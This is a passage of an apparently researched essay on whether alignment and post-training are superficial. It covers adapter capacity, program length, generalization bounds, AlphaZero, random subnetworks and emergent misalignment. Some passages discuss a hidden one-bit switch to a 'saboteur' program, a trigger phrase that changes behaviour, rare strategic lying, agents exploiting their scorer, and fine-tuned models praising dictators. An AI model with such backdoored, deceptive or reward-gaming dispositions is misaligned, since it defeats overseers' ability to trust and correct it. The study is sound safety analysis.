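After post-training (all the training that follows pretraining), about 10,000 bits were enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training brings abilities from pretraining within easy reach. Their definitions also allow the reading that post-training adds information about the task to the weights. C(T_δ) does not depend on the model, so if post-training lowers C(T_δ | θ), it must raise I(T_δ; θ) by the same amount. For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, the estimate of C(T_δ | θ) falls from about 5 million bits to about 10,000, though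 both figures are upper bounds and the true difference could be larger or smaller. Olmo3's developers used 45 billion tokens in post-training, which is plenty of data to supply that information. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's score 24 points above the best that any program got from its base model. These figures cannot show how much of the information was new and how much was a rearrangement of what the model already had.

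### Does performance level off after a few examples?

The oldest criticism of the hypothesis is that a handful of examples is not enough to fully adapt a model. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples in maths, coding, instruction following and questions that require linking two facts. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, with no early plateau.

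They then had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type. Format errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set. In maths, total errors correlated slightly more closely with reasoning errors than with format errors (r² of 0.98 against 0.93). The gap was wider for the linked-fact questions (0.99 against 0.83).

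One of their comparisons casts doubt on how *LIMA* measured success. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the maths-trained copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers to those problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained copy 84.4% of the time and the maths-trained copy 0.24% of the time. Judges who compare whole answers, as LIMA's judges did, can evidently reward a pleasant style over a correct result.

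Raghavendra and colleagues also tested the literal claim that models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question and one that required an extra step, such as naming the father of the singer in the news. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's score on the two-step questions from 12 to 37 out of 100. A copy that had first been trained to reason across linked facts in older material improved from 27 to 55. Its score of 27 before it was trained on the events suggests that some answers were guessable, but the gains are still hard to explain without new knowledge.

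Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that their definition avoids the dispute by specifying a target score. A task can need few bits to reach 70% and many more to reach 95%, so a short program can be enough for a good score even if performance keeps improving beyond it. The figures partly support this. Their maths training set averages about 76 bits per example once compressed, and at that rate the 1,000 examples that lifted Llama 3 to 46.5% would take about 10 kilobytes. The first thousand would take more bits per example than the average, because the set contains many rewordings of the same problems, but the total would still be small.

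The restated hypothesis sets no threshold for length or score, so it is hard to say what result would refute it. It is also now a claim about reaching a fairly good score, while developers who rely on a model to refuse dangerous requests need a very good one.

### Is post-training too expensive to be superficial?

Lambert agrees with much of the hypothesis but calls it wrong. He compares a base model to the chassis a Formula 1 team starts the season with, and post-training to the months of work that make the car faster. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised a small model's average score on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by changing only its post-training.

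Lambert has become more cautious about this "elicitation" view. When Claude 3.7 was new, his blog post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* treated it as another name for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The post took the success of reinforcement learning as the best support for the view, since a few thousand prompts could improve maths more than millions of worked examples. The September 2026 version of his textbook says the view probably holds only for light post-training. Reinforcement learning can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning on maths problems, which raises its scores on other reasoning tests, and Lambert considers this far from superficial. Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of training computation. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours on it for R1, 5% of what it used for pretraining, and by 2026 a single experiment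 on scaling such training could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours.

Task complexity does not answer the point about computation, because it leaves out the computation used in the search. A hundred thousand GPU hours might produce an adapter that fits in a few kilobytes, in which case Lambert would be right and so would Vergara-Browne and colleagues. The amount of computation matters a great deal to developers. It also means that the argument from small size cannot treat a short description as a sign that the change was easy to find.

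### Is everything shallow in the output layer?

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define superficial knowledge by depth in the network instead of program length. Knowledge is superficial if a model can acquire it by retraining only its output layer, the last matrix, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. Changing this layer can replace one word with another but cannot change how the model combines the preceding words. They took base Llama 2 models, froze everything except the output layer and trained that layer to imitate the predictions of Llama 2 Chat, the aligned version. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

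| Version | GSM8K accuracy | Truthful, informative answers | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 34% | 0.66 |
| Base trained on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 42% | 0.84 |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 |

The new layer reproduced all of the safety gain. Across this model and a larger one, it captured on average 58% of the maths gain and 78% of the truthfulness gain. In one maths problem, the base model with the new layer followed the same orderly steps as the chat model but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894, where the chat model correctly got $694. The chat model and the base model differed most in the first ten or so tokens of a response, where the new layer removed nearly all of the difference.

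Training on LIMA's examples made the model less safe than it was before. The hundreds of helpful answers seem to have taught it to comply, and the 13 refusals in the set were too few to offset them.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no natural reason to draw the boundary of the superficial at the output layer, since a model can store knowledge in forms that a linear layer cannot read out. They applied the method to Olmo3-7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. This is unsurprising given the size of the layer, which in Llama 2 7B has 131 million weights, far more than a rank-1 adapter on every layer of the model.

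The two measures disagree because a shallow change can be large and a deep one tiny. Chen and colleagues reattached the extracted layer to a model that had lost its safeguards and restored 88% of the alignment effects. This fits the idea that refusal depends mostly on how a response opens. But they tested direct harmful requests, which are the easiest kind to refuse.

### What the lengths leave out

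Vergara-Browne and colleagues count Python and all its libraries as part of the machine, so the code that runs and trains language models doesn't add to a program's length. They justify this with a theorem that moving from one general-purpose computer to another changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed constant. That constant can be far larger than 4,358 bits, though, because a bare machine would first need all the code in those libraries, which runs to megabytes. The absolute length of a program this short therefore means little, but comparisons on the same machine, such as the one between pretrained and random weights, are sound. Someone could also cheat by putting a whole solution into a library, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they did not, and the most specialised library they used only compresses text with a language model.

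The post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included material based on GSM8K's training problems and IFEval's rules, so the test tasks were not entirely new to the post-trained models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why such short programs were enough after post-training. To separate the effects, they ran the comparison on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They plot those results but do not use them in their argument.

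Each program also does only one task. A few kilobytes may make a model good at school maths, but an assistant must handle thousands of kinds of request with one set of weights. Some of the bits, such as those that teach it to answer a request rather than continue the text, would serve many tasks. Nobody has measured how the total grows as tasks are added.

None of the tasks concerns values or conduct under pressure. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that they say "adapt" rather than "align" so that readers do not confuse their work with AI safety. The definition could cover honesty in principle, but someone would have to specify the situations in which lying would be advantageous, how often each arises, and a rule that detects lies. Two developers with different lists of situations would get different complexities for honesty, and a program that scored well on one list might do badly on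 the other.

They do suggest one safety use for I(T_δ; θ), which is to estimate how much easier a dangerous task becomes once a developer releases a model's weights. A low value would mean that the release makes little difference, but measuring it would again require the unknown length of the shortest program that works without the model.

### What a short description proves

If training selects a program with a short description, its score on the training examples is provably close to its score on new examples of the same kind.

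Suppose a developer draws n problems independently from some distribution, and a program earns between 0 and 1 on each. For one program, chosen before anyone looks at the problems, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard result about averages) limits the chance that its average on the n problems exceeds its true average by t or more to e^(−2nt²). Training chooses the program after looking, so the limit has to hold for every program that training could have chosen. There are 2^L programs of L bits. The chance that at least one of them is off by t or more is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2^L × e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to p and solving for t gives the result. With probability at least 1 − p, the gap between training score and true score is at most

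√((L ln 2 + ln(1/p)) / (2n)).

One example is the 13-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained. Here L is 208 bits, n is about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and p = 0.05 gives 95% confidence. L ln 2 is 144.2 and ln(1/p) is 3.0, so their sum divided by 2n, or 15,000, is 0.0098. The square root is 0.099, so the gap is at most about 10 percentage points.

The adapted model solved 91% of the test problems. If it also solved 91% of its training problems, its true accuracy would be at least 81%. That is above the 76% it scored in that setup before training, but below the 88.2% it scored before training in the other setup. An ordinary rank-1 adapter of 3 million parameters takes 48 million bits, and at that size the formula allows a gap of about 4,700 percentage points between training and true accuracy. Such a bound is called "vacuous" because the gap can never exceed 100 points.

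The bit count must include every choice that depended on the results. If the researchers had tried 1,000 random seeds and kept the best, recording which seed they kept would take 10 more bits, and the bound would rise from 9.9 to 10.1 points.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended this kind of guarantee to Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Bridgewater AIA Labs, the investment firm's research group, took part in the work and helped fund it. The group explains that with about 500,000 training prompts and a target gap of about 10 points, the adapter has to fit into a few kilobytes, less than 1/500 the size of a rank-1 adapter for that model.

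The bound does not include the search for the program, and their method takes advantage of this. They first trained a rank-64 adapter with rewards, without limiting its size. They then trained a TinyLoRA adapter, which has 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, to imitate the larger one token by token. They rounded each of its 3,984 numbers to one of five values and compressed the list. The small adapters kept 84% to 97% of the large ones' accuracy. Training them directly on rewards, without the imitation step, lowered the bounds by 15% on average.

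The table gives the length of each adapter. The last column applies the simple formula above at 95% confidence.

| Task | Training problems | Adapter length | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 13 parameters | 7,500 | 208 bits | 9.9 points |
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 7.7 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 4.9 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 5.4 points |
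| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 3.3 points |

The bounds that Zhu and colleagues report are a few points looser, because they also allow for randomness in the model's answers and for having scored only 4,096 of the problems in each set. These bounds guarantee an accuracy 6 to 11 points below what the small adapters achieved, and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The 51-point gain is on database queries, where the base model scored only about 5%. The checker accepted an answer only between a required pair of markers, so much of that gain may come from learning the format.

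The derivation assumes that the set of possible programs was chosen without using the n problems. That set depends on the base model, because every short program works by modifying it. If the base model was pretrained on the n problems, it may do better on them than on fresh ones, and the guarantee fails. Zhu and colleagues used public datasets, and Qwen's developers could well have included some of them in the pretraining data.

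A more basic limit, as Zhu and colleagues state, is that the guarantee covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training problems. They also tested each adapter on the other three tasks, and nine of the twelve combinations gave a bound above the base model's accuracy. Training on maths helped on all three other tasks, by as much as 25.9 points on general knowledge, while training on database queries lowered the bound for maths to 4 points below the base model's score. These figures come from ordinary testing with labelled problems from the new task and don't depend on the adapter's length. Testing also gives a tighter bound when fresh problems are available. With 4,096 of them, the gap is at most 1.9 points for a program of any length.

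For alignment, the distribution matters more than the number of bits. Suppose a model behaves well unless the prompt contains a certain phrase that never appears in training. If describing that exception takes 20 bits, it raises the bound for the 13-parameter adapter from 9.9 to 10.4 points and leaves the training score unchanged. Even if the distribution stays the same, the bound does not rule out a bad disposition that appears only in rare situations, because it applies to an average. If a model has something to gain by lying in one conversation in a thousand, it can lie in all of those and still be honest 99.9% of the time.

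## Whether a small change can build something new

Premise 3 is that a change as small as alignment training cannot build a complex disposition. Whether that is true depends on what "build" and "complex" mean, and the premise looks much weaker once both words are clearly defined.

### Selection, recombination and construction

Suppose a model shows a new behaviour after training. Training selected the behaviour if part of the base model could already produce it and now just runs more often or on more kinds of input. Training constructed the behaviour if no part of the base model could produce it, so training had to supply the steps. Many real cases fall in between, because a base model may have every step but never combine them. Training then supplies only the connections, which is recombination. An example would be a rank-1 adapter that links an existing representation of danger to an existing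 way of refusing.

One practical way to test whether training selected a behaviour the model already had is to look for a prompt that brings it out of the unchanged model without describing it. The instruction "reason step by step" contains nothing about comparing distances, so if it makes a model compare distances correctly, the model already had that ability. Failing to find such a prompt is weaker evidence that training built the behaviour, because there may be a working prompt that nobody has tried.

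*Writing Weights or Training Them?* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) reports this kind of test on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small Alibaba model. One task had 128 questions about which of two points on a map is closer to a third. With its reasoning mode on, the model answered 13 correctly, mostly because it repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. A published edit that stops the looping by changing only 0.016% of the parameters raised the score to 120. When the researchers restored the original weights, turned the reasoning mode off and asked for step-by-step reasoning in the visible answer, the model scored 123, so the edit had selected an ability that was already there.

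Another task gave a map position, a heading and a landmark, and asked whether the landmark was ahead, behind, left or right. Always giving the same answer scores 32 out of 128. The original model scored 0 in reasoning mode and 38 with visible reasoning, and the edited model scored 28. Explaining the method in the prompt did not help. Nothing the team tried brought out this skill, though the model later learned it with a small adapter.

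### What a limit of n bits rules out

Let m be a message of n bits that contains everything the developers supply. The trained weights are then θ = T(θ₀, s, m), where θ₀ is the base model, s is the list of random numbers used in training, and T is the training procedure. There are 2^n possible messages, so if θ₀, s and T stay fixed, there are at most 2^n possible trained models.

Developers can't reliably produce an arbitrary character if the message they send through training is too short. Suppose there are 2^k equally likely characters and a developer wants one in particular. Training with an n-bit message produces the right one with probability at most 2^(n−k), whatever the procedure. If the message is 20 bits too short, the chance is below one in a million. Random numbers vary the result without steering it. A developer can steer it by trying many seeds and keeping the best model, but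 that choice counts towards the n bits.

The limit of 2^n outcomes does not restrict how complex each outcome can be. Thirty-three bits are enough to pick out any one of the eight billion people alive. If a model could imitate all of them, 33 bits would be enough to determine whose values it acted on, however complex those values were. Even a tiny change also allows an enormous number of outcomes. The 13-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained has 208 bits, which allow about 4 × 10^62.

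Whether premise 3 is true therefore depends on what "complex" means. A disposition's complexity could be the length of its shortest description for someone who already has the base model and the training procedure. Premise 3 is then true almost by definition, because no message shorter than that by more than a small constant can produce the disposition. But nobody has measured that length for honesty or any other disposition, and it may be short. Complexity could also mean the amount of working structure in a network, as when people call a chess program complex. Premise 3 is then false, because computation can turn a short description into a lot of structure.

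### One bit and a hidden program

A network could contain two programs, such as a helpful assistant A and a saboteur B, and run A when a stored bit b is 0 and B when b is 1. Flipping b changes only one number, but it switches the network from A to B, however long or strange B is.

Premise 3 holds for this network, since the flip only selects. But the size of the change does not indicate the size of its effect. The looping edit is fairly close to such a switch in a real model. Its makers reported that it raised accuracy on 500 competition maths problems from 7.9% to 48.1%, with no training. When Yang and colleagues randomly shuffled the edited values within each matrix, the gain on their directional tasks disappeared, so that gain depended on where the values were placed.

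### Structure from computation: AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero is a much harder case for premise 3. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go, but no human games or strategic advice. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights.

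The network takes in a position and produces a probability p for every move and an estimate v of the final result. Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations, favouring moves that look good or that it has rarely tried. The number of simulations that pass through each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p because the program has looked ahead. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the result z. Training then lowers

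(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²,

which moves v towards the actual result and p towards what the search found. The last term keeps the weights small. The next search starts from a better guess, so it finds better moves again.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero played better than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. It passed the leading shogi program in under two hours and the Go program AlphaGo Lee in eight. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so much of its skill must have been in how the network selected moves to examine. It also found all twelve of the most popular human chess openings on its own.

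The rules of chess fit in a few kilobytes of text. The game results add no outside information because the rules determine them, just as an answer key determines the rewards in maths training. The training program was nearly the same for chess, shogi and Go, so a few kilobytes of rules made the difference between a network that plays chess and one that plays Go. The starting weights didn't contain the skill in any useful sense, so training built it from very little outside information. Training for one game did not supply skill at the others. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

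The rest came from computation. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. A short program could play perfect chess by trying every continuation to the end, but it would take far too long to run.

Self-play also avoids a problem with ordinary reward training, in which a model that never succeeds learns nothing. AlphaZero always played an opponent as strong as itself, so the results stayed informative as it improved.

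A defender of premise 3 can reply that AlphaZero changed all its weights, whereas alignment training may change very few. That is correct, so AlphaZero is evidence only about the number of bits supplied. The defender can also say that good chess follows from the rules, while good values don't follow from any short rule. This is partly right, because computation alone can't determine how a particular public would trade privacy against safety, so those bits have to come from people.

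Some dispositions, however, might follow from a short rule and a lot of practice. An agent trained on millions of automatically scored tasks could develop habits that the developers never described and the base model did not have, such as working around obstacles or exploiting the scorer. This is a conjecture based on the analogy with games, but the bit count does not rule it out.

### Selecting from a random network

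One could still argue that AlphaZero's skill was already somewhere in its random starting weights, since a large enough random network has a part that does almost anything. This is almost literally true for image recognition. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) found good classifiers inside random networks without changing any weights.

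The method in "What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?" gives every weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring 30% in each layer, which form a subnetwork. Training changes the scores but not the weights. If an unused weight would have pushed the next unit in a direction that lowers the loss, its score rises, and it may enter the subnetwork. The largest network tested has 69 million weights, and in the best version each weight was one of two values, chosen at random. Its subnetwork of 20.6 million weights classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly. An ordinary trained network with 21.8 million weights did equally well, while training all 69 million weights gave 78.1%.

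There is a simple theoretical reason to expect such subnetworks. Let q be the tiny probability that a random subnetwork behaves like a good trained one. If a network has S subnetworks and we treat them as independent, the chance that none is good is (1 − q)^S. S grows so fast with the network's width that this chance soon approaches zero. The experimental results were consistent with this argument. On a smaller image task, accuracy was best when the method kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, where the number of possible subsets is largest. Widening the network while keeping the subnetwork the same size also improved accuracy.

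But choosing the 30% of 69 million weights that form the subnetwork takes 69 million × h(0.3), or about 61 million bits (7.6 MB). The existence argument also implies that selecting a good network takes information. A search has to go through about 1/q candidates to find a good one, so identifying it takes about log₂(1/q) bits. Describing a good network from scratch, in a code based on the same random weights, would take the same number of bits.

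*Slot Machines* (2021) describes a method that gives each connection in a network K fixed random values and learns which one to use. With two values per connection, a network with about 266,000 connections classified 97.0% of handwritten digits correctly, and its choices take about 33 kB to store. With eight values, it classified 98.2% correctly, and the choices take about 100 kB.

Selecting from enough options amounts to building. A random network contains an image classifier in roughly the way a box of letter tiles contains a novel. Distinguishing selection from construction is useful only when we ask how many bits the selection takes. If a few hundred bits pick out a working behaviour that would take millions to describe from scratch, the base model supplied most of it. If the selection takes about as many bits as the description, training supplied the behaviour, even if every weight the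 network uses was there at the start.

### How much an adapter can hold

An ordinary adapter can store much more information than a short address contains. Tan and colleagues measured this capacity by training adapters to memorise random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a list of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Neither pretraining nor learning other sequences helps to predict a sequence, so if a trained model can encode it in fewer than 704 bits, the saving must be information that training stored.

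The team added up these savings and gave the adapter more and more sequences until the total stopped rising. As a check, they tested the adapters on 1,024 random sequences the adapters had not seen, and the savings were below a quarter of a bit each. The table gives results for a model with 2.2 million parameters.

| What they trained | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
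| Every weight | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank-16 adapter, all layers | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank-5 adapter, MLP layers only | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention layers only | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Rank-1 adapter, all layers | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| 190 trained vectors placed before the input | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, depending on rank and position. Rank-1 adapters on two real language models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figures were still rising when training ended.

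Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 40 million parameters, could hold 80 million bits (10 MB), or 2 bits per parameter. Suppose a developer wrote a 20,000-word statement of the values it wanted the model to have. English compresses to roughly 10 bits a word, so the statement would take up 25 kB, and the adapter could hold it 400 times over. At the same rate, an adapter with 100,000 parameters would be large enough to hold it once.

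The estimate is extrapolated from smaller models, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion. Limited storage therefore cannot support Premise 3 when the adapter is of ordinary size. The training data may be a tighter limit, since 100,000 preference labels supply at most half as much information as the statement contains.

An adapter with enough capacity to memorise a statement of values could recite it, but to act on it a model would also need to know what "honest" means, which it learns in pretraining. Ordinary training also leaves most of an adapter's capacity unused, as Tan and colleagues found with their addition problems.

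They then tested whether the storage depends on what the frozen model has learned. The same rank-16 adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on a model pretrained on Wikipedia text and only 0.71 on a randomly initialised copy. The random model's output layer could not produce large scores, so the model could never give any token a probability above about 2%, and the adapter could save at most half of the 11 bits in each token. When the team added one trainable number that multiplied all the output scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the pretrained one, so the earlier gap was not evidence that adapters need pretrained features. The pretrained model may do a little worse because the adapter first has to override its confident predictions about the next word.

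The information an adapter memorises therefore comes from its training rather than from the base model, and the adapter can memorise it even if the base model was never pretrained. This information has no pattern, so the result does not show that an adapter on a random network could learn a useful skill.

### Skills on random networks

Theory allows it. Zeng and Lee proved in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023) that low-rank adapters can turn almost any frozen network into an exact copy of any smaller target network, if the rank is at least

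width × (depth of target) / (depth of frozen network).

The theorem covers simple networks without attention. Adapters of rank 1,024 could turn a frozen network with 32 layers of width 4,096 into any 8-layer network of that width. Each adapted layer needs 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 parameters, or 268 million over the 32 layers, while the target has only 134 million weights. In general, this construction takes twice as many parameters as the target, so the proof gives no way to build a target using an adapter smaller than the target. It also leaves open whether training would find the right adapter.

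In *A Little Rank Goes a Long Way*, Hazan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by freezing a network's weights at random values and training only low-rank adapters and a few small parts, such as the final classification layer. They report that the adapters recovered 96–100% of the performance of full training. The table shows some of their results, including two in which the frozen weights were pretrained rather than random.

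| Task | Frozen weights | Share of parameters trained | Adapter | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | Random | 3.7% | 96.8% | about 98% |
| Predicting deaths in intensive care (1 is perfect) | Random | 3.7% | 0.832 | 0.836 |
| Classifying small photographs | Random | 38.3% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Recognising types of flower | Pretrained | 1.2% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Judging film reviews | Pretrained | 0.5% | 85.1% | 85.7% |

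The adapters built skills that the random networks did not have. But the tasks are simple, and for photographs the change was more than a third of the network. On the digits, setting the frozen weights to zero made almost no difference at rank 2 and above, so the adapter was itself a small trained network. The pretrained networks have the smallest shares in the table.

The frozen weights can still affect what an adapter does. Hazan and colleagues trained one adapter together with three different random networks. The adapter recognised the digits 1 to 3 when paired with one network, 4 to 6 with another, and 7 to 9 with the third, at 97–99% accuracy in each case. Its weights were identical each time, so nobody could have told from them alone which digits it would recognise.

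Nobody has built a good language model by adding a small adapter to a random network. Hazan and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters on a frozen random transformer of about 900 million parameters. The model needed 5.7 bits to encode each token of new Wikipedia-style text, compared with 4.6 bits after full training. This gap was narrower than at 300 million parameters, and they expect it to keep closing. They trained fewer than 0.5% of the parameters inside the transformer, but that count leaves out the token embeddings, which they also trained. Without its random weights, the finished model takes up 109 MB, of which the adapters account for about 7 MB.

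*LoRA* points out that if the new task were in a different language from the pretraining text, retraining the whole model could certainly do better than a low-rank adapter.

### New facts and new procedures on a pretrained model

A small adapter can add facts to a pretrained model, which is the more relevant case because alignment training starts from one. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, collected questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never answered correctly under any of several prompts. They trained a rank-1 adapter on the MLP layers, with about 1.8 million parameters, on sets of these questions and their answers. The adapter learned sets of up to 500 facts almost without error, and 98% of a set of 3,000.

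The questions came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, which Llama's developers probably used in pretraining, so the adapter may only have strengthened faint memories. That explanation doesn't apply to the random codes that Tan and colleagues planted in training answers, because no base model could have known them. Supervised training still stored most of their bits.

In almost every setup, training on the new facts made the model lose more of what it had known than it gained on questions outside the training set. Its scores on a test of truthfulness fell as the number of new facts rose, and it became more confident and less likely to decline to answer. Mixing in facts the model already knew reduced the damage to its other knowledge, but with ten known facts for each new one, the adapter learned only 48% of the 3,000 new facts in the same number of training passes. A small adapter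 evidently has enough room for the new facts, and the difficulty is adding them without harming the model in other ways.

Yang and colleagues went further and taught the model a procedure. They reused the task of saying whether a landmark is ahead, behind, left or right, along with a second task, StepGame, in which the model works out the relation between two people from a chain of statements such as "C is over there and A is on the right". A program, not a model, wrote the worked solutions used for training. The researchers added a rank-1 adapter with 676,416 parameters, or 0.09% of the model, to the version with the looping edit.

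| Version of the model | Landmark task (out of 128) | StepGame (out of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 38 |
| With the looping edit | 28 | 67 |
| With the edit and the rank-1 adapter | 128 | 198 |

A larger adapter on the unedited base model answered 120 of the 128 landmark questions and 194 of the 200 others correctly, so the edit was not essential. The researchers also trained a control on solutions whose conclusions were wrong in a consistent way, such as always one step clockwise. It gave the wrong answer it had been taught on all 128 landmark questions and 197 of the others. A model that was merely using an existing skill would not have followed the false version so closely, so the content of the procedure came from the training data.

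The base model could already read the questions, subtract coordinates and write out reasoning. Training the adapter taught the model which of these steps to take and in what order, so the change is best described as recombining existing abilities and adding one or two rules.

The learned skill was also narrow. Adapters that had never seen certain sentence patterns still answered 82% of StepGame questions containing them, close to the 95% of an adapter trained on everything. But adapters trained only on easier problems answered 42% of the harder ones, against 93%. On pairs of heading and answer that they had not seen together, adapters scored 33% and 50%, no better than the looping edit within the margin of error. One adapter correctly wrote that for someone facing east "right is south", but then concluded that a landmark to the south was behind.

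The same adapters cut the edited model's accuracy on the map questions about distance from 94% to between 0% and 2%, because the model treated every such question as a StepGame problem and replied "upper-right" when asked to choose between B and C. Yang and colleagues think that training suppressed the old skill but did not erase it.

A narrow procedure that misfires like this is a poor analogy for a disposition. If small adapters usually build such procedures, a broad and coherent change is more likely to have been selected from what the model had already learned than built from scratch.

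Looking inside the model has not settled whether a small change can build something new. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) trained adapters on Google's Gemma-2-9B and compared the directions they added to its internal activity with a published dictionary of 16,384 directions that the base model uses. The average best match had a similarity of about 0.07, where 1 means identical, and the paper presents this as evidence that adapters create new structure. However, a random direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions would have a best match of about 0.067 with that many others by chance. The result may only mean that many of the directions attributed to the adapters were noise that the analysis never trained properly.

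### Where small changes depend on pretraining

The defender's best evidence comes from much smaller changes, the 13-parameter adapters and the programs of about 4,000 bits. These are too small to contain arithmetic and English, so the base model must have supplied them. Consistent with this, the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried on untrained networks failed at school maths.

Pretraining also matters for larger adapters. When Hazan and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights in their flower classifier with random ones, its accuracy fell by about 40 percentage points. *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures a trained update by the fewest bits it can be compressed to while keeping its effect on one particular frozen model, so the same file could contain many bits by this measure on one base model and none on another.

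Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko's *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) discusses a claim by other researchers that a well-pretrained model is surrounded by a dense "thicket" of small changes that improve it on various tasks, so that trying random changes and keeping the good ones works. By the counting argument, keeping the best of 1,000 random changes supplies only about 10 bits.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove that trying random weight changes and keeping the best one can improve a model of any size. If a is the direction that most improves the task and σ is the typical size of the random change to each weight, the expected gain from the best of N tries is about σ‖a‖√(2 ln N). The number of parameters does not appear in this formula. A random change in a billion dimensions is almost at right angles to the useful direction, but it is also very long, and the two effects cancel. The formula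 applies to any network whose score changes smoothly with its weights, including a random one, so it does not by itself show that pretraining helps. To help, pretraining would have to make the score rise more steeply or keep rising over larger weight changes. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko also found that the useful directions shifted within 100 training steps, which fits badly with the idea that each task has one fixed weight change that switches it on.

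Simple skills are an exception at the small end, since a random network can learn to balance a pole by training four numbers. For tasks that involve language, the evidence for each side applies at different sizes:

| Size of the change | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10,000 bits (1.25 kB) | 13-parameter adapters; short prompts and programs | Success depends on pretraining |
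| From about 1 million bits (125 kB), or half a million adapter parameters | Memorised noise; thousands of new facts; the landmark procedure | Small changes can add content that the base model lacks |

Real alignment data mostly falls between the two rows or near their edges, including 100,000 preference labels (at most 12.5 kB) and LIMA's examples (about 94 kB). One result from Yang and colleagues also falls between the rows when measured by its data. They trained a larger, rank-16 adapter on only 448 worked solutions, and it scored 123 out of 128 on the landmark task and 181 out of 200 on StepGame. The solutions supplied about 8 kB if they averaged 150 tokens at 1 bit each.

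Premise 3 is therefore too strong even for a change of a few kilobytes, as long as the base model has the parts and the training data shows how to combine them. Preference labels do not show this. When Yang and colleagues removed the worked steps and trained the same kind of adapter on final answers alone, it scored 30 and 24, slightly worse than always giving the same answer.

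## Whether changes in character are selected or built

A small adapter can teach a model new facts and procedures, but the argument from small size is about dispositions. Much of the best evidence on dispositions comes from experiments that make them worse. Researchers train a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and find that it starts to behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

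### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nadaf (2026) summarises their results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 pre-registered questions.

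The team also trained a model on almost the same code, but with requests that presented it as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Training on secure code did not cause it either, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Most of the effect therefore depended on a few words about why the user wanted the code, which carry far fewer bits than the code itself.

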